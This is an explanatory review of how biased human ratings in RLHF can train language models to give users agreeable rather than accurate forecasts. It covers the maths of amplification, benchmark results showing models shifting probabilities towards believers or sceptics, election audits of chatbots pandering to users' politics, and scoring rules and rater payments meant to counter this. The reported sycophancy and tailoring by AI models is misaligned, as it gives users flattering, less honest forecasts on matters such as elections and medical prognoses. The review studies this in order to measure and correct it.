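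Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distress can shift which answers people reward, so that the recorded preferences are an average over the raters' states. Suppose annotators in a country at war compare two forecasts, one that gives a 65% chance of a ceasefire by the end of the year and one that gives 40%. In quiet weeks they split evenly, but in weeks of heavy bombing 70% of them choose the more hopeful forecast. If 30% of the ratings come from those weeks, the more hopeful forecast wins 56% of all the votes, and under the Bradley–Terry formula its reward is about 0.24 higher than the other's.

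Neither collecting more ratings under the same conditions nor checking whether annotators agree with one another would remove this bias, because all the annotators would be under the same strain. Unlike ordinary sycophancy, the bias can favour a forecast that doesn't match anything the user believes. So far, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from people who compare answers.

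### Ratings of forecasts

Few researchers have asked people to rate predictions attributed to AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game, then gave them invented predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from an AI model, astrology and a personality test. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions and the other half unfavourable ones. People rated the unfavourable predictions as less valid, by 1.19 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), and the gap did not differ significantly between the three sources.

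Participants received favourable or unfavourable predictions at random, so the favourable ones had no better basis. But participants may have both hoped and expected to do well. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, mentions people's hopes and their existing view of themselves as possible reasons, and the design can't separate the two. Because the predictions were fictitious, the experiment also can't show whether anyone preferred a less accurate forecast to a more accurate one. Like the participants, a patient who asks a chatbot about her prognosis gets a prediction about her own life that she can't yet check.

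*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with outcomes, although people had written the forecasts. It used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. In the final season, forecasters read the reasons others had given for their forecasts on the same questions and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, without seeing the probabilities. The researchers analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales and measured how much better or worse each forecast had scored than a median of recent forecasts by others.

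The correlation between average rating and accuracy was 0.07. In a second dataset of 42,809 rationales for forecasts that resolved in 2025, raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecast, and the correlation was 0.19. If ratings and accuracy followed a joint normal distribution, the higher-rated of two rationales would belong to the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time in the first dataset and 56% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

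Single outcomes are so noisy that even an ideal rater would fall far short of 100%, so it is fairer to compare the human raters with another method of judging the same texts. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score each rationale for dozens of good and bad reasoning habits, then combined the scores using results from earlier seasons. In the first set, the combined score reached a correlation of 0.23 (about 57% on the same assumption), so the human raters had missed useful clues. In the second set, the human raters did slightly better than the combined score, which reached 0.16.

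Raters in the first set tended to give higher ratings to longer rationales. The correlation between their ratings and the square root of the word count was 0.62. On the same assumption, the longer of two rationales would get the higher rating about 71% of the time. Length had almost no relation to accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for the other features, extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. The ratings were more useful for identifying the weakest rationales than for ranking the rest, among which higher-rated rationales were not significantly more accurate.

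These raters knew more about forecasting than most annotators or chatbot users do. They had also made their own forecasts on the same questions, so they could have favoured reasons that supported their own answers. A correlation between ratings and accuracy doesn't show whether they did. The comparison with RLHF is also less direct because the raters didn't see the probability. A rater who sees 65% can use it to judge the forecast's quality, but may also like or dislike it.

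No known study has compared people's ratings of AI forecasts on politically or emotionally charged questions with what happened. Whether raters reward agreeable forecasts over accurate ones can therefore only be inferred. The investment experiment included good and bad news but no real outcomes. Partisans rated the political answers, but there were no facts to predict. The tournament had real outcomes but no record of what the raters hoped for.

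The experiments support a fairly strong inference that a user with a stake in the outcome is likely to favour an agreeable answer. If she is like the tournament raters, she recognises accurate forecasts too poorly to offset much of that preference. The ratings of political answers suggest the same preference in an annotator who supports R, but less firmly, because approving of a policy is not the same as believing a forecast. An annotator with no stake in the election may choose the longer answer. None of these experiments shows how many extra votes out of a hundred the 65% forecast would get by being agreeable, and the effect on a model depends on that number and on how much training magnifies it.

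## How biased ratings change a model's forecasts

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model they train. Suppose raters compare forecasts that give party R a 65% and a 40% chance of winning, and choose the agreeable one, 65%, in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Suppose too that the model originally gave each forecast half the time. The best balance between reward and the β × KL penalty for leaving the starting model follows a simple rule:

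new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the odds of the agreeable forecast rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model gives it about 88% of the time. The table shows how often the model would give it with other penalty weights and rater majorities.

| Penalty weight β | Raters choose the agreeable forecast 51% of the time | 55% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
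| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty β is 1, the model gives the agreeable forecast exactly as often as raters chose it. With a smaller penalty, the model exaggerates their preference, because training raises its score rather than matching its forecasts to the raters' votes.

In the 88% case, the model's average forecast for R rises from 52.5% to 62%. If R's true chance is 45%, the model's expected Brier score worsens from about 0.269 to 0.283.

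A real model can state any number, and training shifts its forecasts more if they varied more to begin with, because a model that gives nearly the same number every time has few agreeable forecasts for training to reinforce. Suppose the reward rises steadily with the number, by 0.2 between 40% and 65%, and the model's forecasts for R before training follow a normal distribution around 50%. With β at 0.1, the average forecast shifts by 2 points if the standard deviation is 5 points, and by 8 points if it is 10.

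These calculations assume a perfect reward model and an optimiser that finds the best solution. Real training only approximates both, so the figures show how a small bias can grow but don't measure its size in any actual model.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's view and 0 if it corrects that view. At the optimum, the trained model gives each answer y with probability

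P_trained(y) = P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight. Here it is still the weight itself.) The trained model's rate of agreement is therefore the starting model's average of A × e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate, p, gives

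change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked case, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.2. The change is therefore 0.25 × 6.4 / 4.2 = 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the penalty is heavy, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If it is light, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few of them can decide the result. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.1 below answers that don't agree, but one in ten is so well written that it scores 0.5 above them. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, and with β at 1 they become slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, their share rises from 50% to 94%.

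Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief. This definition doesn't suit forecasts, because months before an election nobody knows whether the belief that R will win is false. But the covariance formula holds for any bounded measure of an answer, including the probability given in it. Training therefore raises the average forecast for R whenever answers with higher forecasts tend to have higher values of e^(r/β), whether or not the evidence supports those forecasts.

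To connect the reward to the raters, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of agreeing and correcting answers, then average over the pairs. If the ratings fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when this number is positive. (If the fit is poor, the number has to exceed an allowance for the error.) It can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 90 to 10 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. Raters who firmly reject blatant flattery can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. They have fewer chances to do this with election forecasts, since neither 65% nor 40% is blatantly wrong.

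Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they will favour answers that repeat their own mistakes. Chatbot users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts.

One set of experiments used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so the reward models had not learned to reward agreement in every case. But raters can look up the answers to these questions, and a reward model trained on ratings of forecasts would have less information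 about which answers are correct.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more answers led to more agreement, and on the other prompts it led to less. This selection can shift answers more than training does, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. If a forecast of 65% always scores slightly above one of 40% and the model gives each half the time, picking the best of four answers gives 65% about 94% of the time.

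Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. They prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. In the worked case, λ is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and leaves the model at 50%. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

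The correction stops training from adding agreement but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. With forecasts, it is also hard to know which beliefs are false. A developer could instead penalise the difference between the forecast a user receives and the one the model gives when nobody states an opinion, but users' opinions sometimes contain information that should change the forecast.

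### A fixed lean and tailoring

If the prompt reveals which side the user is on, biased ratings can teach the model to tailor its forecast to that user. Otherwise, the model has to treat all users alike, and the ratings can only produce a fixed lean towards the outcome that raters as a whole find agreeable.

Suppose 60% of raters support R and 40% oppose it, and each picks the forecast that suits their side 55% of the time. The raters then choose the 65% forecast in 51% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, if prompts don't reveal the user's side, the model gives everyone that forecast 60% of the time. If every prompt does reveal the user's side and users rate their own answers, the model gives the 65% forecast to R's supporters 88% of the time and to its opponents 12% of the time. The average forecast is then 62% for supporters and 43% for opponents, a difference of 19 points between people who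 asked the same question. If supporters and opponents were equally numerous, the model would not favor either forecast overall, but it would tailor its forecasts to each side just as strongly.

If a model consistently favours the party its raters prefer, the bias becomes visible once enough forecasts resolve, because that party wins less often than the model predicted. Tailoring forecasts to each user can escape this check, because forecasts that are too high for one group and too low for the other may be about right on average. Most tests of forecasting ability also miss tailoring because they give the model no sign of who is asking, so a model could rank near the top of such a test and still give users the forecasts they expect.

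Knowing about the bias would only partly protect a user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses a theoretical AI adviser that values both accuracy and the perceived welfare of the person it advises, and so biases its advice towards what that person would like to believe. People who understand this can correct for the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. In the example above, a supporter of R who reads 65% learns little, since she would probably have read 65% whatever the facts were.

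### Forecasts for believers and sceptics

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured tailoring in stated probabilities. Their benchmark tests AI systems for ten kinds of cheating, one of which is sycophancy. It includes seven forecast questions:

- whether regulators will approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040
- whether there will be an mRNA cancer vaccine by 2032
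- whether fusion will supply power to the grid by 2050
- whether quantum computers will show an advantage by 2032
- whether people will land on Mars by 2040
- whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2035
- whether an AI will have a licence to practise law by 2035

The researchers asked three versions of each question, one with no opinion, one from a believer and one from a sceptic. The believer in the Alzheimer's question works in neuroscience and thinks a treatment "is coming sooner than the public realizes". The researchers collected 100 replies to each version from each model, with no system prompt or earlier conversation, and used another model to extract the numbers.

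Each shift is measured as a share of the distance the forecast could move in that direction. If the average forecast is 40% when the user gives no opinion, it can rise 60 points or fall 40, so a rise to 46% and a fall to 36% both count as 10%. By this measure, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 1–7% towards believers and 22–34% towards sceptics, while DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 46–51% in either direction. From a starting point of 40%, the first three would give a believer about 41–44% and a sceptic about 26–31%, while DeepSeek would give a believer about 69% and a sceptic about 21%.

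These results probably overstate how often models tailor their forecasts, because the researchers chose questions on which forecasts had moved in both directions in earlier tests. None of the seven questions is about an election or a war, although the ones on Alzheimer's disease and cancer could matter a great deal to a patient's family.

To test whether models respond to what users hope for, Phan and colleagues also asked them to estimate the chance that an AI bubble would burst within five years. They asked either with no background or after the user mentioned a planned investment that would fail if the bubble burst. Models generally lowered their estimates for the investor, which looks like telling people what they want to hear. But in an earlier trial, every model also lowered its estimate for a short-seller, who would profit from a crash. Some of the change may therefore be a reaction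 to any mention of a financial bet, so the test gives no clear evidence that models respond to users' hopes.

The overall sycophancy score averages the two parts and would be 100 for a model that shifted its forecasts as far as possible. Scores ranged from 9 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to 35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Telling the models not to cheat made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy score went from 9 to 8 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 9 to 11, although similar reminders cut GPT-6 Astra's average score across all ten categories from 47% to 3%. Such an instruction can evidently keep a model from reading a hidden answer key but not from adjusting a probability, perhaps because nothing in the prompt identifies the adjustment as cheating.

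### Answers about elections

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models 573 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They asked each question in 22 versions, some beginning with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". The study produced over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an account by MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where several of the researchers worked.

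A user's stated party changed the order, emphasis and wording of answers more than their basic content. When a self-described Democrat asked about healthcare as a political issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with Democrats' support for wider access and affordability. For a Republican, it began with Republican priorities such as less government involvement and lower costs, then discussed health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Both answers could be fair summaries of the debate, and each user may have found the emphasis helpful.

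Cen and colleagues compared the models' answers by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distance between lists. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive to what users said about themselves, and GPT-4 was generally the least. GPT-4o's answers varied more with a user's party than with other personal details. These distances show only that answers differ, not whether a model gave Democrats a higher probability of a Kamala Harris win than it gave Republicans.

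Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred forecasts from the models' predictions about exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Donald Trump's voters, 20% of Harris's voters and 44% of all voters will call crime an important factor. Those answers are consistent only if Trump has 60% of the vote. The inferred forecasts were inconsistent. GPT-4o's answers on taxes and inflation implied an electorate resembling Trump's supporters, while its answers on education, immigration and racial equality implied one resembling Harris's.

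MIT CSAIL notes that exit-poll predictions also changed when users described themselves. The responses are public, so other researchers could check whether "I am a Democrat" raises the vote share a model implicitly gives Harris. They would need to average over many questions, because inconsistencies in the predictions could easily hide a small effect of party. The models are also old, and a current chatbot's predictions may change more or less with a user's party.

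Cen told Fortune (2025) that developers might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and then adapt to the conversation. For a forecast, this could mean giving the probability first and adapting only the explanation to the user. This would help less when users reveal their politics in the question itself.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues studied longer conversations, in which users' politics emerge gradually. They had a DeepSeek model play five political personas, from far left to far right, each in three tones of voice. Without naming their ideology, the personas argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Agreement was not always a fault, because some of those views were reasonable, such as the mainstream conservative's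 belief that both parties should be able to trust elections.

Each conversation ended with questions of fact, which are more revealing. When the persona asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" over 85% of the time to centrists and liberals, but only about 60–70% of the time to extreme conservatives. In its other answers, it tended to acknowledge "concerns" before explaining that investigators had found no evidence. Grok's rate fell less, from about 75% for liberals to 65% for extreme conservatives. The personas' politics made almost no difference to answers about the main cause of global warming or whether vaccines do more harm than good.

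Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers to the user when a question leaves room for hedging, and otherwise keep to the consensus. If so, forecasts should be especially easy to tailor, since a 62% chance for R is no more plainly false than a 55% chance. However, the audit did not include forecasts. Its personas also expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary conversations.

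### When a user's opinion is evidence

The main objection to all these tests is that forecasters should sometimes move their forecasts towards the user's view. A neuroscientist who says that a treatment for Alzheimer's disease is close may know of promising trials. A model would be wrong to ignore her opinion, and if it raised its forecast by a few points, it might be following Bayes' rule.

The shifts in the three leading models' forecasts in CheatBench could be Bayesian updating. At the middle of their ranges, a forecast of 40% rises to about 42% for a believer and falls to about 29% for a sceptic. The larger fall makes sense if most people in the field are optimistic, because doubt is then more informative than optimism. Suppose everyone in the field is either a believer or a sceptic. The figures would be right if 87% were believers in a world where the treatment arrives by 2040 and 79%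 were believers in a world where it doesn't, which is a plausible difference.

DeepSeek's shifts are much harder to defend. It moved from 40% to 69% for a believer and to 21% for a sceptic, which would be right only if 69% of neuroscientists would be believers when the treatment is going to arrive and 21% when it isn't. Few professions can predict a drug approval fourteen years away that well, and the user is anonymous, with only her own word that she is a neuroscientist.

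In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate treating an opinion as evidence from deferring to the user, without guessing how much an opinion is worth. They asked models for a probability in three situations: when nobody had given an opinion, when a named third person believed the outcome would happen, and when the user believed it. If a model treats an opinion purely as evidence, an unknown user's opinion should count about as much as an unknown third person's. Any extra movement towards the user's opinion is then a sign of sycophancy.

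In one task, Atwell and colleagues asked models to forecast how a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion would end, given only part of the conversation. The other tasks were to judge whether actions were moral and whether they were acceptable in a particular culture. The researchers measured each shift in log odds. The results below are averages for models that gave one direct estimate per question, and the last column converts the total into percentage points for a forecast that starts at 50%.

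| Model | Shift towards a third person's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Total shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 10 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | −0.08 | 0.62 | 13 points |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift would have happened whoever held the opinion, whereas the small Llama model shifted only when the user held it. A test that didn't include a third person's opinion for comparison would make the two models look similarly sycophantic. The extra shift when the user held the opinion was statistically significant for the two commercial models, but it would change a forecast near 50% by less than two percentage points. The larger models that people now use may behave differently from these small ones.

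The comparison is not perfect. As Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, mentioning only a third person's opinion may hint that the user shares it. If it does, some of the model's movement towards that opinion is also sycophancy. Users may also know more than the third person. If someone asks how her own negotiation will end, her opinion deserves more weight than an acquaintance's who has seen only the transcript.

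Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the shifts made models less rational. They took a model's initial probability for an outcome and its estimates of how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, then calculated the updated probability that Bayes' rule requires. Models that had already overreacted to the evidence moved further from that probability when the user agreed with the outcome. Models that had underreacted often moved closer to it, but only because one error offset another. This measure is less helpful against the objection because the calculation gives the user's opinion no value as evidence.

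Training can make a model favour users' opinions less without making it more independent. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama model on its most Bayesian answers, the extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

None of the other tests fully meets the standard of a third-person comparison. CheatBench has no third-person version, and its users claim expertise, so their opinions are more legitimate evidence. The personas in the pandering audit had no such expertise, and one stranger's politics are almost no evidence of who voted in 2020, so they gave ChatGPT little reason to hedge. "I am a Democrat" is also very weak evidence about who will win, but the election study did not measure whether that statement changed a predicted probability.

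A user's wish makes an even clearer test than her belief. If she writes "I hope R wins, though I have no idea whether it will", she has given the model almost no reason to change its forecast, so any consistent movement towards R would be hard to explain as learning from her. Phan and colleagues came closest to running this test with their investor, and the short-seller shows why it also needs a user with the opposite wish.

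### Other possible causes

Even clear evidence of tailoring would not prove that raters caused it. Language models first learn to predict text from the internet and other sources, where people often talk to others who share their views. A model that has learned what usually follows "I am a Republican" may continue in a Republican tone before anyone has rated its answers. Developers can also cause tailoring through a system prompt, a set of instructions added to every conversation, if it tells the model to be supportive or describes the user. Phan and colleagues used no system prompt, which rules out this cause for their results but not the influence of the text the model first learned from.

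The pandering audit contains a hint that the text a model is trained on matters too. Bisbee and colleagues also had their personas ask for restaurants, and the extreme liberal received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan places, compared with the 20% that an equal split among the five personas would give. Raters probably didn't teach the model this by marking down vegan restaurants for conservatives. Bisbee and colleagues think cultural stereotypes in the training data may be responsible, and the same associations could affect what a model tells each side about an election.

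To show that ratings contribute, researchers have to compare a model before and after it learns from them. Shapira and colleagues did this with factual questions and found that the model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning. They also found that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change, which strengthens the case that the ratings are a cause. But the model already agreed with some errors before this training, and the comparison did not involve forecasts. A developer with access to both versions of a model could ask each one the believer's and the sceptic's questions, and see how much the two answers already differed before the ratings.

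## Scoring rules for models and for raters

A developer who doesn't trust ratings can instead reward accuracy with a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A poorly chosen rule can encourage the same error as a biased rater, by giving a forecaster who believes party R has a 40% chance of winning a better expected score for answering 65%.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The proof is short. Let q be the probability that a forecaster believes and p the one she states. The event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − p)², and otherwise the score is p². On average she expects

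q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2qp + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and states p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, because it doesn't depend on p. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes 40%, she expects a score of 0.24 for stating 40% and about 0.30 for stating 65%. This works for an AI model even if it has no beliefs. If training rewards low Brier scores over many questions, the model does best by stating how often events happen given similar evidence.

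Simpler rules can fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a developer gives one point for every forecast on the right side of 50%, as people do when they praise a pundit for "calling" an election. If R's chance is 40%, every forecast below 50% has a 60% probability of earning the point, so 1%, 40% and 49% are equally good. The slightest reward for pleasing R's supporters would then move the forecast from 40% to 49%. Penalizing a forecast by its distance from the outcome is worse. If R's chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is 40%, this equals 0.4 + 0.2p, so the forecaster does best by answering 0%.

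### Penalties for confident mistakes

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = q. The two rules differ most in how they treat a confident forecast that turns out wrong.

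| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic charge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong, and no number of later successes can make up for it. Anyone who trains a model with this rule therefore needs to keep its forecasts within limits, for example between 1% and 99%. Even then, one unlucky forecast of 99% can outweigh dozens of good ones, which makes averages over a few elections very noisy.

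The logarithmic rule's harshness is useful for rare events. Suppose a patient has a 1% risk of a serious complication and a model puts it at 5%. The error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, the same as forecasting 44% for a candidate whose chance of winning is 40%. The logarithmic rule adds about 0.025 for the medical error and 0.003 for the electoral one. Most patients would probably consider overstating a risk fivefold the worse mistake.

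### Mixing accuracy with approval

A developer will rarely want accuracy to be the only reward, since answers should also be clear and considerate. The obvious approach is to add the two together, with weight w on approval and 1 − w on accuracy. Suppose raters want R to win, so that their approval rises by a for each unit of probability. The total reward is

−(1 − w)[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] + wap

Its slope with respect to p is −2(1 − w)(p − q) + wa, which is zero at

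p = q + wa / (2(1 − w))

With q = 0.40, w = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the best report is 0.40 + 0.1/1.6, or about 0.46. An a of 0.5 means that raising the report from 40% to 65% increases approval by 0.125. If approval has half the weight instead of a fifth, the best report is 65%. The Brier score is still proper, but properness guarantees honesty only when the score is the whole reward. A proper rule penalizes exaggeration but doesn't cancel a reward for it, and because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, the first few points are barely penalized.

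The shift from 40% to 46% would be easy to miss because it adds only 0.004 to the expected Brier score, about as much as language models have been improving every three months. A developer checking calibration would need about 250 independent resolved forecasts, all shifted in the same direction, to detect it, but a model that tailored its forecasts to each user could shift some up and others down.

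Raters who reward forecasts close to their own expectations affect a model differently from raters who reward forecasts that favor the outcome they want. Suppose approval falls with the squared distance between the forecast and the 65% that raters expect. With w = 0.2, the best report is a weighted average, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 65% = 45%, which is close to the earlier result. But if the evidence shifts to support 65%, these raters no longer distort the forecast, whereas raters who want R to win push it up to 71%.

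Near 0% and 100%, approval shifts forecasts less under the logarithmic rule than under the Brier score. With the same w and a, a 40% forecast rises to 43% under the logarithmic rule, and a 2% forecast rises to 2.3%. Under the Brier score, the 2% forecast would rise to 8%, which could matter a great deal to a patient with a 2% chance of recovery.

To subtract the distortion afterwards, a developer would need to know a for each rater and subject, because a varies with both and is negative for people who want R to lose. It is safer to score the probability against the outcome and let raters judge only the explanation. The model would state a probability first and then write several explanations of it for raters to compare. As with the kindness ratings, people's feelings about the probability would then apply equally to every explanation.

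Raters' feelings about the outcome can still matter if the number changes what they want from the explanation. R's supporters may prefer an account of a 40% chance that dwells on how R could still win, and training on their choices would produce misleading explanations even when the model states its probability honestly. The developer can check for this by showing the explanation, without the number, to people who have not seen the forecast and asking them what probability it suggests. The developer can then penalise explanations from which readers infer 60% when the model stated 40%.

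### Paying raters for accuracy

Because many outcomes arrive late, developers will still want human judgement on forecasts that have not resolved. They could ask raters for their own probability instead of a preference between two answers, then favour the AI forecast closer to the raters' combined estimate. Once the outcome is known, developers could pay raters based on their Brier scores. Anyone who believes 40% but reports 65% to show support for R would then expect to earn less than by reporting 40%.

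A rater wouldn't lose much by exaggerating. If a perfect forecast earns $10 and the payment falls in proportion to the Brier score, exaggerating by 25 points costs her about 63 cents on average, and exaggerating by 5 points costs 2.5 cents. The developer would have to offer $400 per question to make a five-point exaggeration cost a dollar. Thaler's subjects remained biased under a quadratic payment with similarly low stakes. Yet most experiments suggest that even small sums change people's answers, perhaps because people also take a payment as a sign that accuracy matters.

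For *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna asked nationally representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Because George W. Bush was president, they counted errors that made the economy look good as flattering to Republicans and errors that made it look bad as flattering to Democrats. They counted errors on the estate tax question differently, because Republicans tend to argue that many people pay the tax. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half, and that it shrank further when they also paid people for saying they didn't know.

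*Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024) studied predictions, whereas the studies above, including Thaler's, asked about the present. In the week before the first round of Argentina's presidential election in October 2023, it asked 1,162 students and alumni of a public university to forecast inflation, unemployment, and the official and black-market exchange rates for the dollar. Participants made a separate set of forecasts for a win by each of the three main candidates. Everyone had a chance at one of thirty $100 prizes. Half the participants could earn extra chances through accurate economic forecasts, and the other half through accurate forecasts of unrelated things such as football results and temperatures. Only the forecasts for the eventual winner could be checked, but nobody knew yet who that would be.

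In *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. They collected about 1,000 responses in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and about 1,000 in March 2025, under a Republican one. Some people took part both times. Some participants would receive a fixed $4 a year later. Others could receive up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation.

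*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar experiment that Graham ran in April and May 2025. More than 2,800 Americans predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, and some could earn $2 for naming the correct number.

| Experiment | Measure of the gap | Without accuracy pay | With accuracy pay | Reduction |
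|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues | Errors that flatter one's party minus errors that don't | 11.5 points | 6.1 points | 47% |
| Marino Fages | Highest minus lowest black-market dollar forecast across candidates | 618 pesos | 448 pesos | 28% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch, September 2024 | Distance between the two parties' inflation forecasts | 8.6 points | 2.2 points | 75% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch, March 2025 | The same | 18.2 points | 6.1 points | 66% |
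| Graham, as reported by Dolan | Difference between the parties' economic forecasts | 0.44 standard deviations | 0.38 standard deviations | 14%, not significant |

The 28% in Argentina is the most favourable of that study's main results. Payment did not significantly reduce the overall gaps for inflation or unemployment. The effect on unemployment forecasts depended on whether Marino Fages had told participants the current rate. Payment cut the gap by about 5 points among those he had not told and, if anything, widened it among the rest. A revised version, *Partisan Bias in Economic Forecasts* (Marino-Fages, 2026), nevertheless lists unemployment and the black-market dollar as the forecasts that payment affected most. Some of the gap in dollar forecasts was also reasonable. Even a person with no favourite could expect the dollar to behave differently if Javier Milei won, because he proposed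 to "blow up" the central bank. The gap between each person's forecasts for their favourite and least favourite candidates better measures partisanship, and payment reduced it by 23%, from 471 pesos to 361. Payment mostly made people less gloomy about the candidates they opposed, rather than less hopeful about their own.

The large reductions in the partisan gap in the American inflation experiment depend heavily on extreme answers. In March 2025, Democrats without accuracy pay expected inflation of 14.9% on average, while Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. The medians were 5% and 1.8% without payment and 4% and 2% with it, so payment reduced the gap between medians by a little over a third. Payment seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extreme answers, which would also help explain why Graham, who used the same recruitment platform only weeks later, found so little change.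 His bonus also differed in that people earned nothing for coming close.

### Expressive answers and careless ones

Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that whatever disagreement payment removes was insincere, and they call most of the partisan disagreement "cheap talk". They have a good argument. Payment had its largest effect on Republicans while a Democrat was president and on Democrats while a Republican was. The task and the payment had not changed, so this switch is hard to explain unless people had been expressing displeasure with the government.

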